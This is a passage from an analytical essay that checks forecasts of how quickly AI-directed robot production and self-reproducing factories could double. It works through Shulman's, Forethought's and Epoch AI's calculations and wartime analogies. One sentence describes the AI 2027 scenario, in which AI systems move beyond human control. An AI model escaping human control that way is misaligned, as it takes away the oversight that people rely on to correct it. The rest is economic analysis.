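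He also pointed to living things as proof that physical systems can copy themselves quickly. Cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double in 12 hours, and duckweed in a couple of days. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that larger and more complicated organisms reproduce more slowly, and that an industrial economy is very complicated. Shulman accepted the pattern but thought much of the slowness came from the difficulty of finding food. Within six weeks, farmed chickens with unlimited feed grow far larger than wild adults. Humans also need years to learn, while a company can copy a trained AI system in full.

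AI and animals do differ in learning. The chicken is a less helpful example because a farm supplies its feed, whereas a self-reproducing economy would have to produce its own inputs.

### Would governments permit the building?

Wiblin's more practical doubt was that growth at these rates could eventually mean building thousands of nuclear power stations every couple of months, while the world now struggles to build a dozen a year. Shulman agreed that rich countries severely restrict construction. He noted that limits on building in New York and San Francisco have pushed house prices to several times the cost of construction.

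He replied that restrictions tend to give way when the gains are large enough, and cited China and Dubai, where cities have gone up very quickly. The United Arab Emirates also created favorable conditions to attract business beyond oil. Shulman expected the Emirates to host an industrial explosion if the United States refused to allow one and hosting it could multiply their income a hundredfold. One haven would be enough to begin with. Other governments would loosen their own rules as they saw its wealth and feared its military power. Cheap AI lawyers and officials could speed up the paperwork.

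Nuclear power is a counterexample. Shulman believes that regulation made it uncompetitive in most places even though it was safer than fossil fuels, and that Germany and Japan turned against it for poor reasons. But he thinks the comparison with AI fails because nuclear power's benefits were modest. France got cheap electricity from its reactors, but they didn't enable it to supply the whole world or become many times richer than its neighbors.

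China and Dubai are good evidence that some governments will allow very fast construction. Shulman did not use them to estimate a doubling time, and they would be a poor basis for one because a builder in Dubai can buy steel and machinery from the rest of the world. A regulatory haven could import these too at first. Once it needed more than the world could sell it, other countries would also have to permit new mines and power stations.

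### How others used the car-plant argument

Several later forecasts also use the conversion of car plants, but with different numbers. Todd's is the closest to Shulman's. Kokotajlo had guessed at a tenfold annual increase under wartime urgency, then made a separate guess for a world with superintelligent AI. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems move beyond human control within a few years.

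| Forecast | Robots made per year | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman, 2023 | 1 billion | Robots do more physical work than people in under a year |
| Todd | About 1 billion | Perhaps under 5 years |
| Kokotajlo's comment | 1 billion | About a year after superintelligence |
| *AI 2027* | 12 million (1 million a month) | By the end of 2028, about a year after superintelligence |

Todd also calculated that without the car plants, manufacturers starting from 10,000 robots a year and doubling output annually would need 17 years to reach a billion. He guessed that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history. Most of the difference between 17 years and five therefore comes from assuming that car plants are usable.

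Readers of the post questioned that assumption, and Todd asked people who knew about manufacturing for more information. One reader replied that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. Car plants depend on many nearby suppliers, and machines with many precise joints are still largely handmade, so the reader expected it to take 20 years to go from the laboratory to mass production.

In the LessWrong discussion of the post (which also appears as *Once robots can do physical jobs*), Todd accepted that robots might need twice as much processing per kilogram as cars. He also cited an estimate that the batteries for a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's current lithium production. Another commenter argued that a machine running almost continuously would need far more maintenance than a family car, and Todd agreed that this might double the hardware costs.

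In the same discussion, Kokotajlo supposed that a superintelligent AI system with access to data from Tesla, Ford and others could plan a refit of existing factories in a week. The refit might take six months and yield about a million robots a year, a hundredfold increase on 10,000. To gauge how much good management can achieve, he used his impression that SpaceX moves about five times faster than its rival Blue Origin. Todd found a fivefold speedup plausible, but pointed out that wartime producers had not kept up tenfold growth for five years.

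Tesla has since provided a small real example by replacing two car lines in California with a robot line in about four months, according to *马斯克发布大合照* (2026) from the Chinese news service 财联社. However, Elon Musk expected output to rise slowly at first.

In *AI 2027*, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where AI acts as central planner and governments waive most regulation. AI systems instruct human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, and the scenario links to Shulman's interview with Patel for this idea. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month, only about an 80th of the rate Kokotajlo had suggested for the same stage.

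In an appendix, the writers describe the wartime conversion of car factories to planes and tanks and imagine a similar conversion happening about five times faster because superintelligent AI is in charge. They call this a reasonable guess and say they are very uncertain. As in Shulman's interview, the wartime example supports the conversion but is not the source of the doubling time.

The scenario's doubling time is about a year, or less while the robot economy can still trade with the human one. This figure rests mainly on an estimate that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant has 4.5 million square feet of floor and makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons of cars. The plant would weigh about 590,000 tons if it weighed as much per square foot as the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and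 has 2.77 million square feet of floor. It would then produce its own weight in cars in roughly five months.

The comparison shows how quickly an assembly plant can handle material. But the estimate leaves out the weight of the mills, mines and parts factories that made the steel, glass and batteries, which reach the plant nearly finished. A car plant also can't make concrete or machine tools. The appendix then cites living plants, insects and algae, some of which double in days or hours, as hints that a more advanced robot economy might grow even faster.

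Kokotajlo repeated the wartime comparison in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, in which he imagined turning all car factories into robot factories. Forethought refers readers to Todd's post for estimates of how fast robot production could grow. Todd took the car-plant argument from Shulman, so these works do not independently confirm it.

### A forecast of 10 to 20 years

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated when AI systems could maintain and expand their own physical infrastructure without human help. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, thought this was more likely than not to happen within 10 years. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics and self-driving cars, gave it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years.

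Lee expected it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. He did not think such a prototype was close. Current robot hands lack the touch and precision of human ones, and a robot that breaks down after a week can't replace a human body that can work for decades.

Lee's main example was Starship, a company whose sidewalk robots deliver lunches. Six years earlier the robots had seemed ready to spread everywhere, but they still had not, although the company had grown a great deal. Lee suspected that reliability, maintenance and thin profits had held them back more than any missing invention. Profits might be much less of an obstacle in Shulman's scenario, where a robot does work worth several times its price every year, but breakdowns would be just as serious.

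Cotra replied that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. She thought they were of little use mainly because of poor software, as self-driving cars had been. If so, better AI would make existing designs useful, and the prototype stage would be largely over. She asked whether one should simply extend the trend once everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing growth becomes fairly predictable once it is under way, but said the time needed to make robots durable was much harder to predict.

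Annual doubling of robot output is consistent with Lee's range. If manufacturers made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled output each year, they would have built 100 million in total after about 13 years and a billion after about 17. Forecasts of a year or two depend on something beyond an ordinary production ramp, such as converted car plants, superintelligent management or robots that build robots. Cotra considered humanoid robots but thought superintelligent AI might instead develop small self-replicating machines based on biology.

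Cotra and Lee came closest to agreement on the kind of coaching Shulman had described, in which AI directs people through cameras and earpieces. Cotra asked about a society that worked this way. Lee thought it would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace people at a reasonable cost, although he hoped people would refuse to live that way. He estimated that it would need tens of millions of human workers, because mines, forests and telephone poles are spread around the world and each has a few tasks that a robot can't finish. Shulman expected AI to depend on human hands for less than a year.

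## Where does Forethought's estimate of about one year come from?

AI-directed human work is also the first stage of the industrial explosion in Forethought's research note. Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. In the second stage, automated factories and robots reproduce themselves about once a year. In the third, very small machines eventually reproduce themselves in days or weeks.

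The one-year figure comes from two short calculations in an appendix. One compares the value of American factories with what they produce, and the other compares the price of a humanoid robot with the value of its work. Both assume today's physical technology and unlimited AI labor that matches but does not exceed the best humans. Neither calculation uses the American war economy or East Asian growth. Davidson and Hadshar published the note to get feedback and said they were less confident in its methods and conclusions.

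### The tenfold gain from directing workers

The tenfold gain is the product of three factors:

| Source of the gain | Increase in physical output |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2-fold |
| Better-run organizations | About 3-fold |
| More people doing manual work | About 2-fold |

These multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10.

The first factor comes from studies of how much output varies among workers in the same job. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. If output follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above the mean would produce 1.6 times the average. A similar study implies 1.9 times. For organizations, Davidson and Hadshar use two standard deviations instead of three, because AI could quickly improve planning but not equipment. Firms two standard deviations above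 the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average.

Forethought cites no study for the third factor, which comes from office workers moving to manual jobs. The manual workforce can double this way only if at least half of all workers now do something else. That is plausible in rich countries but less so where most people farm. Shulman expected a tenfold gain from the same move because he counted only the time workers spend moving their hands.

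A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Forethought's note reported that the researcher David Manheim objected to the bell curve. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, AI direction could much more than double output. That depends on whether coaching can pass on whatever makes those workers exceptional, and we can't learn that from a study of differences in output.

A shortage of machines would have the opposite effect. Doubling both the number of manual workers and the output of each is like quadrupling labor. With α at 0.35, as in GATE, that would raise output only about 2.5-fold if the number of machines stayed the same. A threefold gain from better organization would bring the total to about sevenfold. Whether the total is sevenfold or tenfold, it is a one-time gain. Tenfold growth is a little over three doublings, and after that only more machines or better technology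 can raise output further.

### Factories that make factories

The first method asks how long manufacturers would take to produce capital worth as much as the capital they already have:

T = K / V

K is the value of manufacturers' factories and equipment, and V is their value added in a year, which is the value of what they make minus the cost of the materials and services they buy. Forethought takes both numbers from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. American manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value, so T is about 2.1 years.

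The note gives both amounts in billions when they should be in trillions, but this doesn't affect the ratio. Its summary table also inverts the formula, dividing value added by capital, which would give about half a year. The worked calculation correctly divides capital by value added.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time in both directions. They treat the fact that complex factories often take more than a year to build as a small problem, because some very ambitious ones have been built faster. Labor makes up roughly half the cost of producing capital, and robots would have costs of their own, but they expect running factories day and night to more than make up for this. Finally, they think AI could manage the machines better than people do and shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to between six months and one year.

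The factor of two to four shortens the estimate from two years to "1 year or less". Davidson and Hadshar derive it from the same twofold and threefold gains they used for human workers. Together those gains multiply to six, which they reduce because factories are hard to build quickly. The factor is based on how much better the best human workers and firms are than the average, not on results from any factory that AI has run.

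The simple ratio leaves out two effects that partly cancel. New machines can start producing before the whole set has doubled, which speeds growth up. But a factory under construction produces nothing, which slows it down. If a new factory takes L years to build and its owners reinvest everything, the growth rate g satisfies

g × e^(g × L) = m × V / K

where m is the gain from AI management. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by g.

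| Gain from AI management | Simple ratio | Immediate reinvestment, no construction lag | Immediate reinvestment, one-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 months | 17 months | 24 months |
| 2-fold | 12 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| 4-fold | 6 months | 4 months | 10 months |

With a construction lag of one year, doubling takes between 10 and 15 months over Forethought's range of management gains. "About a year" is still a fair summary, but a doubling time well below a year is harder to reach. The lag matters more as the machines become more productive, and with a fourfold gain it more than doubles the doubling time.

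Reinvestment matters even more. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the note's authors acknowledged that the estimate assumes people reinvest all output. They now consume about 80 percent of it, and if that continued, doublings would take five times as long. Ignoring the construction lag and management gains, cutting reinvestment to 20 percent would lengthen the doubling time from 17 months to about seven years. If 5 percent of the machinery also wore out each year, it would be about 15 years. Much of the predicted speed therefore comes from people reinvesting more of their output, as well as from the machines. Full automation would make reinvestment more attractive, since extra machines would no longer run short of workers, but it would not force anyone to consume less.

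The data also cover only manufacturing. Factories buy ore, electricity and buildings from other industries, and value added leaves those purchases out. When a reader worried about raw materials, one of the authors suggested imagining the world's whole stock of capital devoted to mining and to building more factories. That would be a good test, but it requires figures for mines, power stations and construction companies as well as for manufacturers. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* explains that Binder's later calculation includes these industries and also gives roughly annual doubling. The two calculations are not wholly independent, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the first method.

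### Robots that pay for themselves

The second method resembles Shulman's payback sum. Forethought imagines humanoid robots that can do every physical task as well as a person and reproduce with no human help. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with good direction, be twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. Humanoid robots cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to make. At $100,000, a robot would pay for itself in five months. (The note's table inverts this formula too, dividing the worker's wage by the robot's cost.)

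Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short for two reasons. First, faster doubling raises capital costs, which Shulman also allowed for. If owners now spread the cost of a factory over ten years, doubling in two years would make the factory add five times as much to the price of each robot. Second, building quickly costs extra. New factories now take one to two years to build, and doubling the number of robots in five months would require building factories in weeks.

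They judge that both problems fade at a doubling time of about two years, so they lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They reason partly that a robot produces six times as much value in two years as in five months. The correct figure is 4.8 times, which is slightly less than the fivefold rise in factory costs, though only part of a robot's price goes to the factory.

The range holds up when the two effects are combined in one equation:

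T = (C / V) × (1 − k + k × 10 / T)

C is the robot's present cost, V is the value of its yearly work, and k is the share of the cost that pays for factories and equipment. T is in years. T comes to about 13 months if k is 20 percent and about 24 months if k is 100 percent.

The last adjustment shortens the estimate again. Davidson and Hadshar halve the doubling time, assuming that half of a robot's cost now pays for human thinking and that AI makes this thinking free. This cut is too large, because faster doubling also raises the factory cost per robot. Halving C in the equation reduces the range by about 30 percent, from 13–24 months to 9–17 months, which is still close to a year. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method than on the first.

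### "About a year" and "a few years"

The note gives two different estimates of the doubling time. Its summary on LessWrong says about a year, and the main text says "on the order of a year, rather than a month or a decade". The appendix concludes that it is "on the order of a few years, rather than months or decades", but a later calculation in the same appendix starts from a doubling time of one year.

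Over ten years, robots that double every year increase about a thousandfold, while robots that double every three years increase about tenfold. The two methods produce the one-year figure. Davidson and Hadshar write "a few years" just after they turn from the imagined robots to the real world, where they give three reasons to expect doubling times toward the shorter end of their range. The first two are that people would help to build the first robots and that companies could reassign existing plants before they had to build new ones, and the third is historical.

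### Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars

Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years, according to Forethought. That is growth of about 41 percent a year, or 32-fold in a decade. Forethought's sentence about them gives no dates and does not specify whether annual sales or the number in use doubled.

The consumer goods' doubling time of two years is longer than the one year or less that the two methods gave, so these cases do not support the shorter end of the range. Taken at face value, they fit the closing estimate of a few years better than the headline estimate of one year.

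Davidson and Hadshar do not explain why they chose these goods over wartime aircraft or tanks. One advantage of these goods is that their growth lasted longer. American tank output rose sixfold in 1942 but only 18 percent in 1943, whereas a good that doubles every two years for a decade has overcome repeated shortages of parts, factories and trained workers. Another advantage is that companies expanded production to sell to willing customers, which is closer to how a peacetime robot industry would probably begin. Governments subsidized solar panels and electric cars, but they did not ban competing products or take over factories.

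The goods are therefore evidence that manufacturers can keep multiplying the output of a complicated product for years. They may understate what manufacturers could do, since many buyers wait until an old phone or car needs replacing. Buyers would have much less reason to wait to buy a robot that earned back its price in months.

These three cases can't show how fast a capital base reproduces itself. Panel makers bought glass, machinery and electricity from a much larger economy, and phones do not make more phones. All three are production ramps like the wartime cases, and differ mainly in that they lasted longer and needed less compulsion.

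The note also uses historical evidence on robot growth and factory construction. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, which is growth of about 12 percent a year. Davidson and Hadshar treat this as the pace of an industry that still depends on human workers, and their estimate requires robots to multiply about six times faster. For construction, they link to Tesla's Shanghai plant as an example of a factory built in less than a year. Denain and Rivière report that new factories usually take 10 to 12 months in China, and can take as little as six to nine, but take two years or more in most Western countries.

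The note refers to wartime production only through a link to Todd's post on converting car factories, which sketches how companies might switch existing plants to making robots. Conversion affects only how quickly the first robots might appear.

### How later doublings would get shorter

The one-year doubling time is an estimate for the start of the second stage. Forethought expects later doublings to take less time, because each halving of the cost of making robots would double their growth rate.

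How quickly costs fall depends on the experience curve, which is a learning curve for cost instead of labor. Davidson and Hadshar had no reliable curve for robots, so they collected estimates from other industries. Production of computers and other hardware must double between 1 and 2.5 times to halve the cost. The range is 2 to 10 doublings for energy industries and 1 to 10 for chemicals, and the figure for the whole economy is 3. The investment company ARK Invest estimates 1 doubling for robots but did not publish its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar settle on a range of 1 to 5 for robots.

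If the first doubling takes a year and improvement is steady, the consequences are as follows:

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling | Expansion before the doubling time reaches one week | Time this takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 52-fold | About 2 years |
| 3 | 21 percent | About 140,000-fold | Just under 5 years |
| 5 | 13 percent | About 380 million-fold | About 7.5 years |

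The early doublings take up almost all of the time, so the estimate depends heavily on the starting figure. If the first doubling took three years instead of one, every time in the last column would be about three times as long.

Forethought checked whether the Earth has room for this much growth. If robots used 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth, and each needed 100 watts, as a human body does, there could be 100 trillion of them. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids when the note appeared, which leaves room for a billionfold increase. Before robots reached this limit, the doubling time would fall to a few days on the slowest curve, where halving the cost takes five doublings, or to a few hours if it takes three.

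Extrapolating a curve over a billionfold increase is much bolder than using one to estimate the next few doublings. The estimates for farming, computer chips and the whole economy are also based on accumulated research spending instead of units produced, so using them for robots assumes that research doubles whenever the number of robots does. The growth rate doubles only if everything the robots need gets cheaper too. Davidson and Hadshar accept that one slow-improving kind of factory, machine or infrastructure could hold back the rest.

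In the LessWrong discussion, a reader argued that the curves should be steeper for superintelligent AI, because it would need fewer experiments to learn the same amount. One of the note's authors initially expected a one-time jump in speed instead. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot, it would be as fast after 10 billion robots as people would have been after 100 billion, and it would then improve at the ordinary rate. The reader asked whether ten-year-olds building robots would follow the same curve as Tesla, only ten times further behind. The author thought the children would stop improving much sooner, and came to accept that a permanently steeper curve for superintelligence was plausible. This does not affect the one-year starting figure, which is based on AI no more capable than the best humans.

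### Mines, sunlight and biological limits

Other readers thought that raw materials would hold back the early doublings. One of them cited average times for opening a mine: more than ten years to find a deposit and confirm it is worth mining, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction. The reader added that robots can build mines only where the minerals are.

One of the authors replied in the comments on Forethought's note that the analysis leaves out delays caused by people, such as permits, and asked how much faster construction would go if robots worked day and night on ten times the budget. The author also argued that a three-year construction time does not limit the economy to doubling every three years, because companies could build enough mines in each three-year cycle to multiply mining capacity eightfold.

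The arithmetic is correct, but to keep pace with annual doubling, the mines under construction at any moment would need seven times the capacity of all the mines in operation. Work on each mine would have to start when the economy was an eighth of the size it would be when the mine opened. This seems manageable for minerals that take up a small part of total investment, but much harder if power stations and refineries had similar delays.

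Davidson and Hadshar argue more generally that shortages of materials have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or improved their mining. The economy has grown by a factor of between 10,000 and 100,000 over the past 10,000 years. Based on that record, one reader would be surprised if shortages stopped the economy from growing another tenfold, but not particularly surprised if they stopped it before it grew another thousandfold. The record therefore supports the first few doublings much better than the billionfold expansion in the note's last calculation.

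Energy sets a firmer limit with present technology, because a solar-powered factory has to collect enough energy to make the panels for its successor. One commenter cited a review that put the energy payback time of solar panels at one to four years, and a Brazilian study that put a wind turbine's at about half a year. Storage for cloudy or windless days would add to both. Shulman's figure for the best panels was under a year, which is close to only the low end of the review's range. Another reader replied that physics doesn't require a year, since duckweed also runs on sunlight and reproduces faster than that. This answers the objection for later technology, but the one-year estimate assumes today's technology, so a purely solar-powered economy would need panels with payback times near the low end of the range to achieve it.

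The note bases its eventual limit of days or weeks on how fast animal populations can double. Fruit flies can do it in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar called this an upper bound on the speed of robot reproduction, but a reader objected that engineers might do better than evolution, and one of them agreed that "upper bound" was wrong. The true limit could be faster. It could also be slower, because a self-reproducing economy must be able to make every machine it uses, whereas animals reproduce without having to build anything like a steel mill.

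Davidson discussed the subject again with MacAskill in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, an episode of Forethought's *ForeCast* podcast released on January 22, 2026. Their topics included the case for weekly doubling times and the limits natural resources would impose. They also renamed the last two stages "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing". Weekly doubling is within the range the 2025 note gave for the late stages, so it is compatible with a first doubling that takes about a year.

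Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* relies more on history, using Britain as a precedent. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar increase would give the United States about 70 percent. The comparison is about how far one country can pull ahead of others. Britain's rise took many decades, so it doesn't support a doubling time of one year.

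## How does Epoch AI turn wartime ramps into robot doubling times?

Wartime production, which Forethought barely used in its estimate, is central to Denain and Rivière's April 2026 report for Epoch AI. They supposed that robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, and used six products for which a war had abruptly raised demand to estimate how much faster manufacturers would then expand. They concluded that the annual output of quadrupeds, or four-legged robots, could double every 5 to 8 months, and that of more established types of robot every 10 to 16 months.

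These figures describe production ramps. Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. They leave out robots building robots, so their doubling times measure something different from the self-reproduction rate of a whole economy, which Binder calculates in *The AI industrial explosion part 1*.

The imagined surge in demand for robots has not happened. According to *What work can robots do?* (2026), an index by the AI company Anthropic, robots can already perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. They compete with people on cost in only 0.3 percent of job tasks, and if prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. A surge would therefore require much cheaper robots as well as more capable ones.

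### Robot production in 2025

Denain and Rivière start from the growth in annual output between 2022 and 2025. The table's last column shows their doubling times as annual production multipliers.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual output | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months | 4.0 |
| Quadrupeds | About 81,000 | 10 months | 2.30 |
| Drones | About 16 million | 33 months | 1.29 |
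| Wheeled robots | About 33 million | 42 months | 1.22 |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 98 months | 1.09 |

Epoch AI trusts the quadruped trend more than the humanoid one because quadruped makers have an established market in inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese manufacturers have also undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90 percent, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners.

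Growth in the older categories can pick up again. Robotic arms were established by the 1990s, and after a long plateau, China's industrial expansion set off new growth in the 2010s.

Other counts of humanoids show that this trend is unsettled. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* puts 2025 output at more than 20,000, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2024. That tenfold rise implies a doubling time of under four months rather than six, but only about 10 percent of the robots went into real-world use. More recently, Koetsier's *Agibot Shipped A Staggering 5,000 Humanoid Robots In The Last 3 Months* reports that the Shanghai company shipped as many humanoids in those three months as in its previous three years. At that pace, Agibot alone would ship 20,000 in a year, which exceeds the other count of world output in 2025, though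 possibly not Interact Analysis's.

Denain and Rivière also extend the trends to 2031 and describe a world with about 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. These appear to be stocks, not annual output. If drone production kept doubling every 33 months, manufacturers would make about 73 million drones in 2031, but the total ever made would exceed 300 million.

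### Six wartime demand shocks

For each wartime case, Denain and Rivière compare the annual multipliers before and after the shock. The last two columns below follow from their figures.

| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | After divided by before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.24 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.74 | 6 months |
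| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.45 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.19 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

(FPV, or first-person-view, drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through a video feed.)

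From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that a demand shock raises the annual multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Soviet tanks set the bottom of that range and American fighters the top, with shells and American tanks in between. Rubber and drones fall outside the range, and including them would widen it to between 1.2 and 4.7.

Denain and Rivière say the narrower range covers "the most comparable cases". They do not explain in the main text why rubber and drones are less comparable, and they put the details of their method in a separate notes document. One could reasonably drop rubber, since that industry started from almost nothing and most robot types are well past that stage. Dropping drones is harder to justify, because they are the only product in the table that is also one of the five robot types. Leaving them out also raises the bottom of the range.

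The drone figures may be a poor measure of the shock. Denain and Rivière write that FPV production grew from artisans' workshops to more than 2 million drones a year. At 1.32-fold a year, output would little more than double in three years, so that multiplier cannot describe a rise from workshops to millions. It may instead reflect a much larger existing market.

Russian figures show faster growth. Ukranews' *Russia sharply increases drone production*, which relays a Bloomberg report on official statistics, gives average growth of 68 percent in 2025 and a year-on-year rise of 117 percent in April 2026. Dividing a multiplier of 1.68 by the earlier 1.11 would give a ratio of 1.5, inside the published range. This is only a rough check because it mixes one country's output with a worldwide baseline. Russian tank production, meanwhile, was approaching capacity.

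The multipliers after each shock are averages, and can hide large changes from year to year. The 4.47 for American tanks matches the average annual growth in output from 1940 to 1943, but output rose 12-fold in 1941, sixfold in 1942 and only 18 percent in 1943. Denain and Rivière say that faster growth can last for years while the demand is real. For tanks it lasted two years, until the army cut its requirements.

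### From multipliers to doubling times

The method multiplies a robot's current annual multiplier, m, by a wartime acceleration, r, of 1.4 or 2.2 before converting it into a doubling time in months, T:

T = 12 × ln 2 / ln (m × r)

Quadruped output has an annual growth multiplier of 2.30. Multiplying this by 1.4 gives 3.2, a doubling time of about 7 months, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives 5.1, a doubling time of about 5 months. These results nearly match Denain and Rivière's range of 5 to 8 months.

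The same calculation does not reproduce the published range of 10 to 16 months for mature robots. It gives 8 to 14 months for drones, 8 to 16 for wheeled robots and 10 to 20 for robotic arms, so the combined range is 8 to 20 months. No single starting rate explains the difference, because multiplying any one rate by 1.4 and by 2.2 gives a wider spread than 10 to 16 months.

Denain and Rivière's projection for 2030 fits the wider range better. If drone output follows its present trend until the end of 2027, it reaches about 26 million a year. If the annual growth multiplier is then 1.4 to 2.2 times its present value for three years, output reaches about 155 to 600 million, very close to the 150 to 600 million they project for drones and wheeled robots. Doubling times of 10 to 16 months would give only about 125 to 320 million. The published range for mature robots is therefore best treated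 as approximate.

### Scaling growth rates instead

The choice to multiply a product's annual growth multiplier by the wartime acceleration affects the results, because it assumes that a shock adds the same number of doublings per year to every product, however fast that product was growing before. An acceleration of 1.4 adds about half a doubling a year, and 2.2 adds a little over one. Growth in robotic arms is now only about an eighth of a doubling a year, so nearly all of their projected growth comes from the wartime cases.

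One could instead assume that a shock multiplies the growth rate itself. The continuous growth rate is the natural logarithm of the annual multiplier, so the acceleration becomes

q = ln (multiplier after) / ln (multiplier before)

and the new doubling time is the old one divided by q. For American fighters, q is 1.03 / 0.223, or 4.6. For Soviet tanks it is 2.3 and for American tanks 1.6. FPV drones, which had the smallest acceleration by the published method, now come second among the cases that can be measured, at 2.7. Rubber and shells have no usable value, because their growth before the shock was about zero and any acceleration from zero is infinitely large.

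The table applies both methods to annual output, using the published range of 1.4 to 2.2 for multipliers and the wartime range of 1.6 to 4.6 for growth rates.

| Type of robot | Current doubling time | Scaling the multiplier | Scaling the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrupeds | 10 months | 5 to 7 months | 2 to 6 months |
| Drones | 33 months | 8 to 14 months | 7 to 21 months |
| Wheeled robots | 42 months | 8 to 16 months | 9 to 26 months |
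| Robotic arms | 98 months | 10 to 20 months | 21 to 62 months |

The estimate for robotic arms changes the most. Under the published method, their output would double in less than two years even in the slowest case, but scaling the growth rate gives a doubling time of two to five years.

Neither method works well for every product. Scaling growth rates gives implausible results for products that are already growing fast. If a humanoid industry that was doubling its output every 9 months sped up 4.6-fold, it would double about every two months and go from 200,000 robots a year to about 70 billion in three years. The published method is easier to defend for mature products. Robot arm makers expand slowly mainly because their customers don't need many more arms, so their current growth is a poor guide to how quickly they could build factories if orders rose sharply.

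The choice of method matters much less if a forecaster compares products that were growing at similar speeds beforehand. American tank output was already growing 2.57-fold a year, close to quadrupeds' 2.30-fold, and with tanks as the only precedent, both methods give a doubling time of about 6 months for quadruped output. Robotic arms' prior growth is closest to that of FPV drones, which the published range leaves out. With drones as the precedent, both methods give a doubling time of about three years for arms. But artillery shell output was also growing slowly before its shock, and it suggests a little over one year for arms if the forecaster scales the multiplier. A single estimate for arms therefore depends on whether they are more like drones or shells.

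### What the wartime cases add to the 2030 projection

To turn the doubling times into numbers of robots, Denain and Rivière suppose that the shock arrives at the end of 2027. They expect humanoid output to be about 200,000 a year by then, with growth having slowed to a doubling every 9 months. They project output of 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

Output that doubles every 9 months grows 2.52-fold a year, and the shock raises that to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. Over three years, output grows between 44-fold and 170-fold, to between 9 and 34 million a year. The same steps take quadruped output from 500,000 a year to between 17 and 65 million, compared with a published range of 15 to 60 million.

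Much of this growth would happen without a shock. If humanoid output doubled every 9 months for three years, it would grow 16-fold, to 3.2 million a year. The wartime cases multiply that by 2.7 to 10.6. At the low end, the projection therefore depends much more on the existing trend than on the wartime multiplier, and Denain and Rivière trust that trend less than any other part of the projection.

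The high end requires output to grow 5.5-fold a year for three years, but no product in the table grew that fast on average. Synthetic rubber came closest at 4.65-fold, and it started from almost nothing.

### Building and converting factories

Denain and Rivière then make a separate estimate based on factories and parts. A robot factory needs a building, but installing and testing the production line inside it usually matters more. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. They consider this one of the better comparisons because assembling a humanoid is closer to assembling a car than to most other manufacturing. If money were not a constraint, they think a robot factory would take about 6 to 9 months in China and two years or more elsewhere.

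These delays are about as long as the doubling times, so manufacturers would have to build factories for far more than their current output. If output doubled every 6 months and a factory took 9 months to build, the factories under construction would need about 1.8 times the capacity of those already running. If a factory took two years to build, they would need 15 times the capacity of those already running.

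A ramp can do this if investors will pay for many factories at once. It would be harder for a self-reproducing economy, which has no outside suppliers. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, Binder shows that once construction takes as long as a doubling, construction time becomes the main limit on such an economy's growth, and more productive machines help only slightly.

Converting car plants would save the most time in the West, because companies in China can build a new plant just as quickly. Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting an American assembly plant takes 6 to 10 months, citing Ford's 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, which took 8 to 10 months to switch from combustion-engine cars to electric ones. That plant still makes vehicles, so a switch to robots might take longer. Tesla replaced two car lines with a robot line in about four months, which is a closer comparison,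 though it converted only part of a plant.

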